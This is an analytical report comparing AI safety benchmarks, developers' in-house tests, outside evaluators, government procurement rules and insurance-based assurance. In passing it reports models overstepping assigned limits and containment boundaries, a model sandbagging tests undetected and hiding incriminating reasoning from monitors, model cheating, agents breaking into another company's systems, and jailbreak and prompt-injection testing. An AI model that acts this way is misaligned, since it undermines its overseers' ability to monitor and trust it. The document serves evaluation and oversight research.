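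Scores from this kind of reuse would be hard to compare. A developer that scored its chatbot with an open-source evaluator such as Llama Guard could also use the same evaluator to filter the chatbot's answers. MLCommons keeps its official evaluator secret to prevent this.

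## What safety tests do developers rely on instead?

Anthropic and OpenAI rely mainly on tests they design themselves. Some are content tests, which check whether a model gives harmful answers and cover many of the same hazards as AILuminate. Others are threshold tests, which check whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it tends to act against its instructions. The companies use threshold tests to decide whether a model is risky enough to require stronger safeguards under their own policies.

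### How OpenAI tests for harmful answers

OpenAI's main content test for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, is a set of conversations called the Production Benchmarks. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the conversations represent difficult cases from real use of OpenAI's products, and OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models weren't yet handling well. OpenAI therefore warns that the error rates don't show how often Astra gives bad answers in ordinary use.

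OpenAI publishes a safe completion rate, which is the share of cases where the model's response and actions are allowed under OpenAI's safety policies. It measures this rate on the model alone, without the filters that protect its products.

OpenAI explains on its evaluations hub that it scored its earlier content tests with an autograder, a tool that marks answers automatically. The autograder checked whether each answer was unsafe under OpenAI's rules and, separately, whether the model complied with harmless requests. A model that refused everything would fail the second check, which AILuminate lacks. OpenAI still measures both for Astra and reports that Astra did better on both than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

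The way OpenAI chose the prompts may explain part of the improvement. Suppose two models each fail 10% of prompts and their failures are unrelated. If a company builds a test only from prompts that the older model failed, the older model will score near 0% and the newer one about 90%, even though neither is safer. OpenAI's selection may be much less extreme, but it still favours models that came out after the test. OpenAI acknowledges this for one of its jailbreak tests, saying that lower scores for older models are "expected" because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

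Attacker models, including OpenAI's own GPT-Red, wrote the prompts for that jailbreak test. OpenAI took half of them from an attacker it hadn't used to generate Astra's training data, to check whether Astra could also resist unfamiliar attacks.

A second jailbreak test is harder because the attacker reads Astra's answers and adjusts over several turns. OpenAI counts a success only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Under this rule, a model that resisted 99% of attacks would succeed about 90% of the time with ten attempts but only about 37% of the time with a hundred, if each attack were independent.

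OpenAI also has content tests for situations that a single prompt can't reproduce. In one test, a user's intent to commit violence or self-harm becomes clear only over the whole conversation. Another checks what Astra does when it can take actions through connected services, because an agent can cause harm even if its final message is harmless.

### How Anthropic tests for harmful answers

Anthropic bases its standard content tests partly on its Usage Policy, the rules for what customers may do with its models. It reports how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. It also tests longer conversations, in which Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations.

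An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to Anthropic's card. It gave harmful answers to about 22 in every 1,000 such requests. Its harmless response rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than that of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic relies heavily on its own models for evaluation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of that model's card is Claude evaluating Claude. A grader from the same family may share the tested model's blind spots and so pass answers that an unrelated grader would fail. MLCommons reduces this risk by combining several evaluator models, though outsiders can't check its choice of models.

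Anthropic sometimes fixes a model's weakness without changing the model itself. In its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and could improve in some areas of child safety. It said it largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. A company that builds a product through the API writes its own system prompt, so it may not benefit from that fix.

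### Which results decide a release

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 even though it did worse than Opus 5 on several content tests, with declines on single prompts and in longer conversations. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it also refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated. Anthropic still described the model's standard content results as "broadly comparable" to those of Opus 5.

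Findings about whether a model had reached a risk threshold had more visible consequences. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for helping to make known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic therefore released Opus 5.5 with the same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1.

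Anthropic also considered whether AI was speeding up its own research. It concluded that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its scientists and engineers, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

Cybersecurity results affected the product most directly. Because of Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities, Anthropic temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Customers who buy Opus 5.5 for security work may therefore often get answers from Opus 4.8.

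OpenAI's clearest example also comes from cybersecurity. Astra is its first model to reach Critical, a risk threshold for cyber capability set in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI used benchmarks and expert-led tests, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. In one test, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox, which is meant to isolate harmful code, and ran commands on the computer.

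After finding that Astra might be at the Critical level, OpenAI tightened controls on its staff's use of the model. It encrypted saved copies, monitored all use of the model with tools, and paused work that didn't meet the new requirements. It also introduced alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended and can block it from internal use.

Content tests may still affect a release. OpenAI says it runs them without filters to make sure the model's underlying behaviour meets its "safety bar", so a bad enough result could presumably cause a delay. But a moderate decline doesn't have to delay a release, as Anthropic's decision on Opus 5.5 shows.

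Developers could not settle these threshold decisions with an AILuminate grade, because it doesn't measure how much a model could help someone who got past its refusals.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a safety threshold takes judgement as well as test scores. In Mowshowitz's account of the Opus 4.6 release, Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the next safety level for autonomous research, and the company went ahead with the release on the basis of a staff survey. He described a process in which one team tests the model, a second critiques the findings, a Responsible Scaling Officer receives them and the chief executive decides. He thought this system had broken down, but that every other company's was worse.

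Later models had the same problem. Mowshowitz wrote in his review of Claude Opus 5 that the model had saturated the autonomy tests, meaning it scored too high for them to be informative. Anthropic instead judged several risks by comparing Opus 5 with its Mythos models. To help with these decisions, a consortium would need harder threshold tests rather than another content test.

### Can the companies' results be compared?

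Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how often their newest models overstep their limits when working as agents. Help Net Security reported that Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. OpenAI reported that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer might conclude from the larger reduction that Opus 5.5 is better behaved than Astra.

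The figures don't support this conclusion, because each company compared its new model only with its own earlier models. Suppose Opus 5 overstepped its limits in 40 of every 1,000 tasks and Sol in 6. Opus 5.5 would then do so in 6 and Astra in 3, so Astra would be better behaved despite its smaller improvement. If Opus 5 and Sol had both overstepped their limits in 40, Opus 5.5 would do so in 6 and Astra in 20.

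Knowing the starting rates would not be enough to rank the models either:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Published change | About 85% fewer attempts | Roughly half as many flags |
| Earlier model | Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Tasks | A test of attempts to cross containment boundaries | A simulation using more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent |
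| What counts | Attempts to get around limits | Flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour |

A test focused on boundaries probably gives a model more reasons to cross one than ordinary programming does, so Anthropic's figure might come from a higher base rate even if the two models behaved identically.

The companies also count different things. Anthropic said that every attempt by Opus 5.5 was low severity and that the model reported each one itself. If both companies used the same severity scale, none of those attempts would count under OpenAI's rule. OpenAI's figure also depends on its monitor, since a more sensitive one would produce more flags for the same behaviour.

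Results on harmful requests have the same problem. Anthropic's 97.84% covers requests across its chosen categories, while OpenAI's Production Benchmarks focus on cases that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI could therefore report a much lower percentage for an equally safe model. The companies also judge answers by different policies, so they might disagree about whether an answer is safe.

Safeguards also make scores harder to compare, even within one company's card. OpenAI runs its Production Benchmarks without system-level safeguards, but tests Astra's behaviour towards teenagers with its under-18 protections on. A difference between those two scores could come from the prompts or from the protections.

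An official AILuminate run would remove most of these differences for chatbot answers, but it would not settle the question about agents.

### What developers gain from testing in-house

A developer can test versions of a model that the public never sees. Anthropic used a helpful-only variant of Opus 5.5, which had reduced safety training, to test whether the model could plan and run a covert influence campaign. The released model might have refused the task, which would have shown little about its ability. The variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

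Developers can also examine a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI checks it for signs that Astra is thinking about how it will be graded. This matters because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. MLCommons sees only the answers in an official AILuminate run, so it can't make the same check.

This advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

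In-house prompts can also be more realistic than the ones contractors wrote for AILuminate. OpenAI can build tests from its own production data. It can also keep the prompts private, which makes it harder for other companies to train on them.

Developers can adapt their tests quickly. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation. OpenAI had new alignment tests in place by the time it released Astra on 3 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company has also broadened its alignment tests, adding longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. The delays to MLCommons' Chinese and Hindi tests suggest that a consortium that settles design questions by consensus would struggle to move this quickly.

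Finally, a company can fit a test to its product. OpenAI has stricter rules for users under 18 than for adults, and it tests whether Astra follows them in six areas, including eating disorders and emotional reliance. A school choosing a chatbot may find these results more relevant than a general grade, but they don't show whether a competitor's chatbot would treat pupils better.

### What outsiders lose

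Companies that design their own tests can also choose which results to publish. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, criticised Google for naming tests in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025) without giving the results. NVIDIA similarly named tests without giving results for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

AILuminate leaves less room for this because MLCommons publishes the official results, but it doesn't remove the problem, since developers can opt out.

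In-house tests also change between releases, which makes it hard to follow one company's progress. Anthropic made three changes for Mythos Preview, according to *Section 8*:

- It added a category for illegal and controlled substances.
- It split suicide and self-harm from disordered eating.
- It merged child grooming and sexualisation into one test of child sexual abuse and exploitation.

These changes could mislead someone comparing the headline rates. Mowshowitz gives a harmless response rate of 99.78% for Opus 4.5, and *Section 8* gives about 99.2% for Opus 4.6 and 97.84% for Mythos Preview. The drop may reflect a harder test rather than less safe models. The new drugs category could account for some of it, since illegal substances were also the main reason for the later decline in Opus 5.5. Anthropic had also added more difficult safeguard tests for Opus 4.6.

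Developers have good reason to change a test once nearly every model scores above 99%, because they learn almost nothing from the small differences that remain. OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks because models were scoring near the maximum on its earlier tests, and it retired two prompt injection tests for the same reason. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Astra is already close to the limit on a replacement test, where its success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

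OpenAI deals with the changes by retesting some older models and printing their scores next to the new ones. It warns that readers generally shouldn't compare these scores with those in earlier cards. Readers can therefore fairly compare the models OpenAI picks, but they don't get a long-term record. AILuminate doesn't provide one either, but if many companies used the same version, a buyer could at least compare their models at a given time.

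Developers can change the thresholds as well as the tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes sections on updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel chemical and biological weapons. Better knowledge of a risk can justify a new threshold, but outsiders have more reason to wonder whether commercial pressure influenced the change when the same company writes the test, runs it and sets the threshold.

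Developers' published results can also contain mistakes. On 22 September, almost three weeks after publishing Astra's card, OpenAI corrected its results on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had run the test with the wrong settings. It recorded the correction in a public change log, which is good practice. Outsiders would have trouble finding a similar mistake in a test with private prompts, since they can't run the test themselves.

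In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz proposed that all AI labs run every test that any of them runs. This would allow direct comparisons without a consortium, and no lab could avoid a test it expected to do badly on. But labs would have to share private prompts with competitors, who could train on them. They would also need to agree on a grader. MLCommons already handles both problems for AILuminate by holding the official prompts and running the evaluator itself.

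### Outside evaluators

Developers add some outside checks to their own tests, such as academic benchmarks. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic included StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak test, among its in-house safeguard tests. Readers still depend on the developer to run such a test properly and report the result.

Companies also invite specialists to test a model before release. Anthropic named Frontier Design and METR as evaluators of Opus 5.5, and OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks, to test Astra against prompt injections. Government AI institutes also test some models before release, using methods they choose.

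METR's work on Opus 5.5 shows how limited such a check can be. METR (2026) wanted to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had 10 business days of API access and tested the model on five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a popular AI research competition, and one on reasoning about conceptual arguments.

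Anthropic said METR's findings were consistent with its own conclusion about AI research. This is useful support, because METR sells no models and was not paid for the work. But METR said it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic complied with any particular threshold in its policies, and it did not try to judge whether the model was aligned.

METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. The terms were stricter when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post (METR, 2026). Readers can't tell whether either company's review removed anything important.

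In exchange, METR got access that an ordinary customer wouldn't have. OpenAI let it see Sol's raw chain of thought and use a "railfree" version of the model, and answered questions about its risks. An official AILuminate run doesn't include such access, but the developer can't edit the grade.

Even when the same organisation evaluates two companies' models, the results may not be comparable. For Sol, METR began with its Time Horizon suite, which measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's cheating. Its five tasks for Opus 5.5 addressed a different question, so readers can't tell from the two reports which model is more capable or safer.

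Evaluators could learn more if they worked inside the companies. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported that month.

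Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. In the launch post, it called the model its first release since the call to pace the frontier and then mentioned the outside evaluators. The post is not evidence that Anthropic had already carried out the pledge, because METR's 10 business days of access must have begun before 12 September, and METR described access through an API rather than a place inside the company.

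METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes assessments that closer access to a developer could make possible. METR recommends looking at the developer's internal incidents, asking whether training might have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment, and analysing whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them. These assessments depend on records and safeguards that MLCommons can't examine by sending prompts to a model.

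Embedded evaluators would not automatically make companies easier to compare. If Anthropic and OpenAI chose different evaluators, or let the same one investigate different questions, buyers would have two detailed reports but no common scale for comparing them. The companies could address this by having their evaluators run the same benchmark alongside their own investigations.

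## Do buyers, auditors and insurers ask for consortium results?

Customers could push AI developers towards a shared test by refusing to buy models without a result on it. In its two 2025 memoranda on buying AI, the White House Office of Management and Budget told US federal agencies to collect test evidence from vendors and run their own tests, but it didn't name AILuminate or any other benchmark.

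### How US agencies test what they buy

The budget office's director, Russell Vought, signed the first memorandum, M-25-22, in April 2025. The memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to test vendors' systems, as far as practicable, when evaluating proposals. The contract must then let the agency keep testing the system it has bought, for example every quarter.

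An agency must use data that it has defined for its own evaluations. Vought adds that the vendor should not have access to this data, and that the data should be as similar as possible to what the system will handle in use.

A government agency can't substitute an AILuminate grade for its own tests. MLCommons hides the official prompts from vendors, but the agency has no say in them, and they have little in common with most government work. A tax agency's chatbot, for example, mostly gets questions about tax, and AILuminate wouldn't show whether it answers them correctly. An agency could still use the grade as extra evidence.

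Agencies may also let the vendor do the testing, but they must then monitor it closely and, if practicable, require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. It would be hard for an official AILuminate grade to meet this standard, because an agency can't check the result without details that are kept secret to stop developers from gaming the test.

M-25-22 doesn't cover national security systems or common commercial products that merely have AI built in, such as word processors. Thousands of civil servants could therefore use a built-in writing assistant that no agency has tested under these rules.

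Some agencies may share tests privately. Vought instructed the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy through, to build an online repository of tools and contract language for buying AI. Only executive-branch agencies can use it, so outsiders might not know if agencies shared a safety test there.

### What vendors must show

The second memorandum, M-26-04, applies to large language models. President Trump had ordered agencies to buy only models that are truthful and politically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explained in December how agencies should write this requirement into contracts.

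Agencies must request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; resources for users; and a way for users to report bad outputs. Vought notes that the cards often include benchmark scores. An agency would see an AILuminate grade if the developer had put one in its card, but it would have to accept the developer's choice of tests. NVIDIA's card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, has no safety scores.

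If an agency needs more information, it can request the vendor's bias results and an explanation of its methods. It can also request benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy on "ambiguous versus straightforward questions". The quoted phrase fits BBQ, the stereotype test in NVIDIA's cards, but Vought doesn't require a specific benchmark.

AILuminate would be an odd choice for this purpose. Vought tells agencies to focus these extra requests on matters directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality, and AILuminate grades neither the accuracy of advice nor political bias. An agency that wanted to know whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would have good reason to look at an AILuminate grade, but it would need to justify the request on grounds other than truthfulness and neutrality.

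M-26-04 shows how a benchmark could become compulsory. Vought says agencies should make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a problem. If an agency included a minimum benchmark score among these requirements, vendors would have to meet it or risk losing the contract. Agencies may also use vendors' disclosures to compare bids if the solicitation lists the factors.

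Individual departments have turned memorandum M-26-04 into their own purchasing rules. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a mandatory policy for the whole department, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### Tests that the government keeps to itself

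GSA went further in its first draft of a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which gave the government the right to test a system for safety at any time "using its own benchmarks". The contractor had to provide tools for running these benchmarks automatically on the live system, as configured for government users.

GSA released that draft in March, revised it in June and issued the final clause on 28 September, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It could apply widely, since the law firm Alston & Bird reported that GSA intended the June version for government-wide contracts such as the Federal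 Supply Schedule.

The final clause still lets the government run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choice, and suspend use of a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause applies only when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into or comes out of the model.

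This right could increase demand for safety testing without increasing demand for consortium results. An agency that can test the live system itself has less need for a vendor's grade, particularly if the grade applies to a public API and the agency uses different settings and filters.

An agency could also run a consortium benchmark without anyone outside knowing. In the March draft, GSA classed the government's benchmarks and test data as government data and said it had no obligation to disclose them, so a contractor could have failed a test without learning what was in it.

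Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised the final clause for lacking clear criteria. She told FedScoop in *'Hallelujah'* that she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and that contractors and the educated public should be able to understand the requirements. A shared benchmark with written rules for each hazard would be one way to make the requirements clearer, though agencies would still have to agree on what counts as ideological.

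Government buyers may also want models to answer requests that a model should refuse to score well on a safety benchmark. The March draft barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. If a police analyst asked a model how someone built a seized bomb, a refusal would count as safe on AILuminate, but it could have breached the draft clause if it came from the vendor's policies. GSA limited this rule by saying that vendors would not have to retrain a model or change its weights.

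The final clause gives contractors some reason to run safety tests regularly. It requires them to tell the government within seven days about a material change that significantly weakens a model's safety guardrails. To notice such a change, a contractor needs comparable results from before and after an update. A fixed shared benchmark could provide these results, but so could the contractor's own test.

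Certificates have a clearer place in these contracts than benchmark grades. Contractors must check that subcontractors can handle government data properly. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), they can show this with attestations and existing audit or certification materials, such as those from FedRAMP, the government's security authorisation programme for cloud services. An AILuminate grade wouldn't help, because it measures harmful answers, not data security.

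### The AILuminate Global Assurance Program

MLCommons designed its Global Assurance Program partly for companies that buy AI. When it announced the program in February 2026, it named Google, Microsoft, the chipmaker Qualcomm and the accounting firm KPMG among the backers. MLCommons described nearly all of the program in the future tense, although parts build on tests it already ran.

| Part of the program | Plan in February 2026 | Existing AILuminate work |
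|---|---|---|
| Testing as a service | Developers build private benchmarks into their work before a release | Practice tests and official tests |
| Risk label | A simple label for managers and purchasing staff | Five grades, from Poor to Excellent |
| Regional versions | A framework for adapting tests to regions, languages and industries | English and French grades, a draft Chinese test, and a Hindi test in development |

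The announcement did not include a label, a technical specification for one or a launch date. None of the four named backers committed in it to requiring AILuminate grades from suppliers or relying on them in an audit. Google and Microsoft develop models that MLCommons grades, so their support is stronger evidence that some developers accept the idea of a shared test than that customers want one.

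MLCommons invited companies that evaluate or deploy AI to begin referring to AILuminate "benchmarks and risk labels" when they assess vendors, but it had not yet designed the labels. A company that followed this advice at once could have asked only for a grade, and a recent model might not have had one.

A label that plainly shows whether a system is suitable for a given use could help buyers. Few of them will know what AILuminate's reference system is, and MLCommons describes the grade "Good" in conflicting ways.

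Simplifying the result further could also mislead buyers. A label with only the word "Good" would hide the difference between Mistral Large with and without its moderation filter, so it would need to identify the exact system and the date of the grade.

Companies that build products on someone else's model would have to test again anyway. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, held a workshop with MLCommons in October 2024. Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice* reports that participants wanted different evaluations for companies that develop a model, those that adapt it and those that integrate it into a product. It recommends that integrators keep testing because models change with updates.

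A buyer could therefore use an AILuminate grade to shortlist models and then run its own tests on the finished product. MLCommons could help by testing customers' own systems, but it describes its new testing service mainly in terms of developers' work before a release.

### Banks and their own tests

Banking should be a promising market for shared tests, because banks already report standard risk measures that supervisors compare. For example, regulators use capital ratios to judge whether a bank could absorb losses. MLCommons has set up a Financial Services Working Group to develop comparable tests of AI agents. Its members include several banks, and one of its chairs is Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

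The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a consultation report on responsible AI adoption on 10 June 2026. MLCommons replied on 8 July with a letter, *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026). The group wrote that AI providers cite their own evaluations and financial institutions build custom internal tests, which leaves risk managers, auditors and bank examiners with little they can compare across firms or vendors.

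Suppose one bank tests an AI agent on 500 of its customer complaints and another tests a different agent on 200 loan applications. If both report a 98% success rate, a supervisor can't tell which agent is more reliable, because the tasks differ and the banks may not define success the same way.

MLCommons described efforts to provide standards and certification for AI bought from outside suppliers as "relatively small in scale and influence currently". It blamed high start-up costs and uncertainty over whether regulators would recognise the results. These problems can reinforce each other. For example, banks have little reason to pay for a test that their supervisor may ignore, and if few banks use it, the supervisor has little reason to recognise it.

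The letter is useful evidence partly because MLCommons was asking regulators to support shared benchmarks, so it had good reason to mention any bank that chose suppliers by their AILuminate grades. It mentioned its safety and jailbreak benchmarks only in passing, without naming AILuminate or claiming that any bank relied on them. But MLCommons may have left AILuminate out because the letter was mainly about agents, which AILuminate doesn't grade.

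MLCommons also had an interest in making the gap sound large, because the case for its own work is stronger if banks' current testing appears fragmented. It asked the Financial Stability Board to prioritise standardised evaluations of agents and named itself as the kind of neutral party that could bring together the expertise to build them.

MLCommons's claims about what is holding banks back need more caution than its admission that standards have little influence. It called assurance the "binding constraint" on responsible AI adoption but offered no survey of banks to support this. Banks might also hesitate because agents make too many mistakes or cost too much to connect to old systems, and a shared benchmark would measure only the mistakes.

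MLCommons had firmer evidence on regulatory uncertainty. It pointed out that the US Federal Reserve revised its guidance on model risk in April 2026 and excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A US bank therefore can't use this guidance to learn what test evidence its supervisor expects for a chatbot or an agent. MLCommons also said that US banking agencies plan to ask the public for information on managing AI risk.

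The letter also makes a reasonable argument for neutral testing, which is that evidence is more credible when the party selling a system hasn't produced it. This applies imperfectly to MLCommons, because its more than 125 members and partners include companies that sell AI models. A bank would still get more independence from an official MLCommons grade than from a developer's own test.

Even if banks wanted a consortium result, they couldn't use AILuminate to answer some of their most important questions. Suppose a bank's chatbot quotes a customer the wrong fee for repaying a mortgage early and adds a disclaimer suggesting that they consult an adviser. Under AILuminate's rules on specialised advice, the disclaimer could make this answer acceptable, but the bank might still have to compensate the customer.

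MLCommons wants narrower tests for agents. It told the Financial Stability Board that assessors should evaluate an agent with its tools and controls, in a specified setting, against a list of permitted and prohibited actions. A test might check whether an agent that may issue refunds of up to $100 ever issues a larger one. The result would apply to that agent in that role and wouldn't support a general claim that the underlying model is safe.

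MLCommons also argued that standard evaluation results should specify the system version and how long the results are valid. The same rule could improve AILuminate, because buyers would know when to ask for a new test.

### Certificates for organisations and agents

Companies that want outside assurance can instead buy certification to an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and procedures. When it announced the Global Assurance Program, MLCommons argued that such standards don't specify the measurements needed to show that a particular model performs within acceptable limits. It presented AILuminate as a way to supply those measurements.

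This is a fair description of the difference, although MLCommons benefits from making it. A company with an excellent process for approving chatbots could still approve one that gives dangerous answers, and a chatbot could get a high AILuminate grade even if the company behind it had no plan for dealing with complaints. A careful buyer might reasonably want evidence about both the company's process and the chatbot's answers.

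AIUC-1 covers more of this because it combines tests of an AI agent with checks on how its owner governs it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification, auditing and insurance for agents, developed the standard with a consortium of more than 250 corporate security leaders. In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced that its US firm was the first Big Four accounting firm to obtain the certification, for an agent called aIQ Capture.

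aIQ Capture went through more than 900 technical tests, covering invented facts, harmful content, high-risk subjects and prompt injection. KPMG's announcement didn't give the agent's scores or the number of tests it failed, so it wouldn't help a customer choose between aIQ Capture and another certified agent. Other holders of the certificate include Harvey, an AI product for lawyers, and Cursor, an AI coding tool.

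KPMG said that AIUC-1 puts several existing frameworks into practice:

- ISO 42001
- the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework
- the EU AI Act
- a list of ten common security weaknesses in language models from OWASP, a software security group

None of these is a benchmark, and KPMG didn't mention AILuminate or MLCommons in the announcement. AIUC might still have used some of AILuminate's openly licensed demo prompts.

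The omission is striking because MLCommons had named KPMG as a backer of the consortium's own assurance program only six months earlier. KPMG needed assurance for an agent rather than a chatbot, so the omission isn't necessarily a rejection of AILuminate. But it shows that a company can support the consortium and still need a different scheme when it has a product to sell.

AIUC-1 isn't a consortium safety benchmark in the sense used here. A single company, AIUC, is behind it, and the consortium that KPMG described consists of security leaders from large companies, many of which are probably customers of AI developers. They may understand what buyers want better than a group that includes many model developers. But AIUC has its own conflict of interest, because it sells both the certification and insurance for the agents it certifies.

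### What insurers want from a test

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, which all have staff in the MLCommons working group, are also founding members of the Appia Foundation. Appia is developing specifications that assessors could use to check whether an AI system meets its legal, commercial and technical requirements. Appia's members also include Armilla AI, the first insurer to join, and companies that use AI, such as Mastercard and Siemens.

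In *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, Armilla's Philip Dawson (2026) describes how Appia divides its work into two layers, one on what rules and standards require and another on how assessors can evaluate whether a system complies. A deployer could then rely on its supplier's evidence, and an insurer could use the same evidence when deciding whether to offer cover.

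Appia could use a shared benchmark in its second layer. Dawson expects that no single test will capture everything that matters, and he wants a common basis for comparing many assessments. AILuminate could be one of those assessments, though he doesn't mention it or MLCommons. He does mention Singapore's AI Verify, the testing initiative whose foundation helped MLCommons develop its benchmark.

| Form of assurance | What it covers | Evidence behind it | Status in August 2026 |
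|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate grade | A chatbot system in one language | Answers to 12,000 hidden prompts | MLCommons had published English and French grades |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's management of AI | Policies and procedures | KPMG held one |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent and its governance | Technical tests and checks on controls | KPMG and several AI companies held one |
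| Appia specifications | AI systems in many industries | Reusable assessment criteria | In development |

Insurers have reason to be sceptical of benchmark grades. Dawson explains that an underwriter works out how a system could fail, how likely each failure is and how much it would cost. In his view, benchmarks can be useful but rarely capture how a system behaves in operation, and an insurer can't infer the probability or severity of a loss from a score.

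Suppose a hardware shop and a health service deploy the same chatbot, so both systems have the same grade. The chatbot gives violating responses to 0.4% of hazardous requests. If the shop's chatbot gets 100 such requests a year and the health service's gets 100,000, the insurer would expect 0.4 violating responses from the shop's and 400 from the health service's. If one violating response in 100 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $50,000, the expected annual cost is $200 for the shop and $200,000 for the health service.

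The grade would still help with part of this calculation. If the health service switched to a chatbot with half the rate of violating responses, its expected cost would fall to $100,000 if nothing else changed. But the insurer would need the underlying percentage to calculate this, because a single AILuminate grade covers a range of rates. It would also need to know whether real patients' requests resemble the benchmark's prompts.

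Armilla sells insurance and has long worked on independent assessments of AI, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise what benchmarks leave out. Its argument is still sound, because no general test can show how often a particular company's customers will make dangerous requests.

Insurers could eventually create demand that public purchasing rules haven't created. Dawson points to Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894 with support from fire insurers, which gave buyers a way to tell whether electrical products met recognised safety expectations. If AI insurers charged less for systems with a good official grade, developers would have a financial reason to get one even if no government required it. Insurers would first need claims data showing that systems with better grades cause smaller losses, but Dawson says existing litigation mostly concerns older, less capable systems.

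## Do government AI institutes and standards bodies use consortium benchmarks?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, an open-source toolkit for testing AI models, and a list of benchmarks that anyone can run in it. On 20 June 2026, UK AISI's *Evals* listed tests of coding, science, law, cybersecurity and safety, but did not include AILuminate or mention MLCommons.

### What the UK institute offers evaluators

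Evaluators who use Inspect can choose from several tests that overlap with AILuminate:

| Test | What it checks | Items in Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| AIR Bench | Answers across risk categories taken from government regulations and company policies | 5,694 |
| The Art of Saying No | Whether a model declines requests it shouldn't fulfil | 1,001 |
| FORTRESS | Answers to expert-written adversarial prompts on national security and public safety | 500 |
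| StrongREJECT | Resistance to jailbreaks | 324 |
| XSTest | Whether a model wrongly refuses safe requests | 250 |
| AgentHarm | Whether an agent goes along with malicious requests, such as fraud | 176 |

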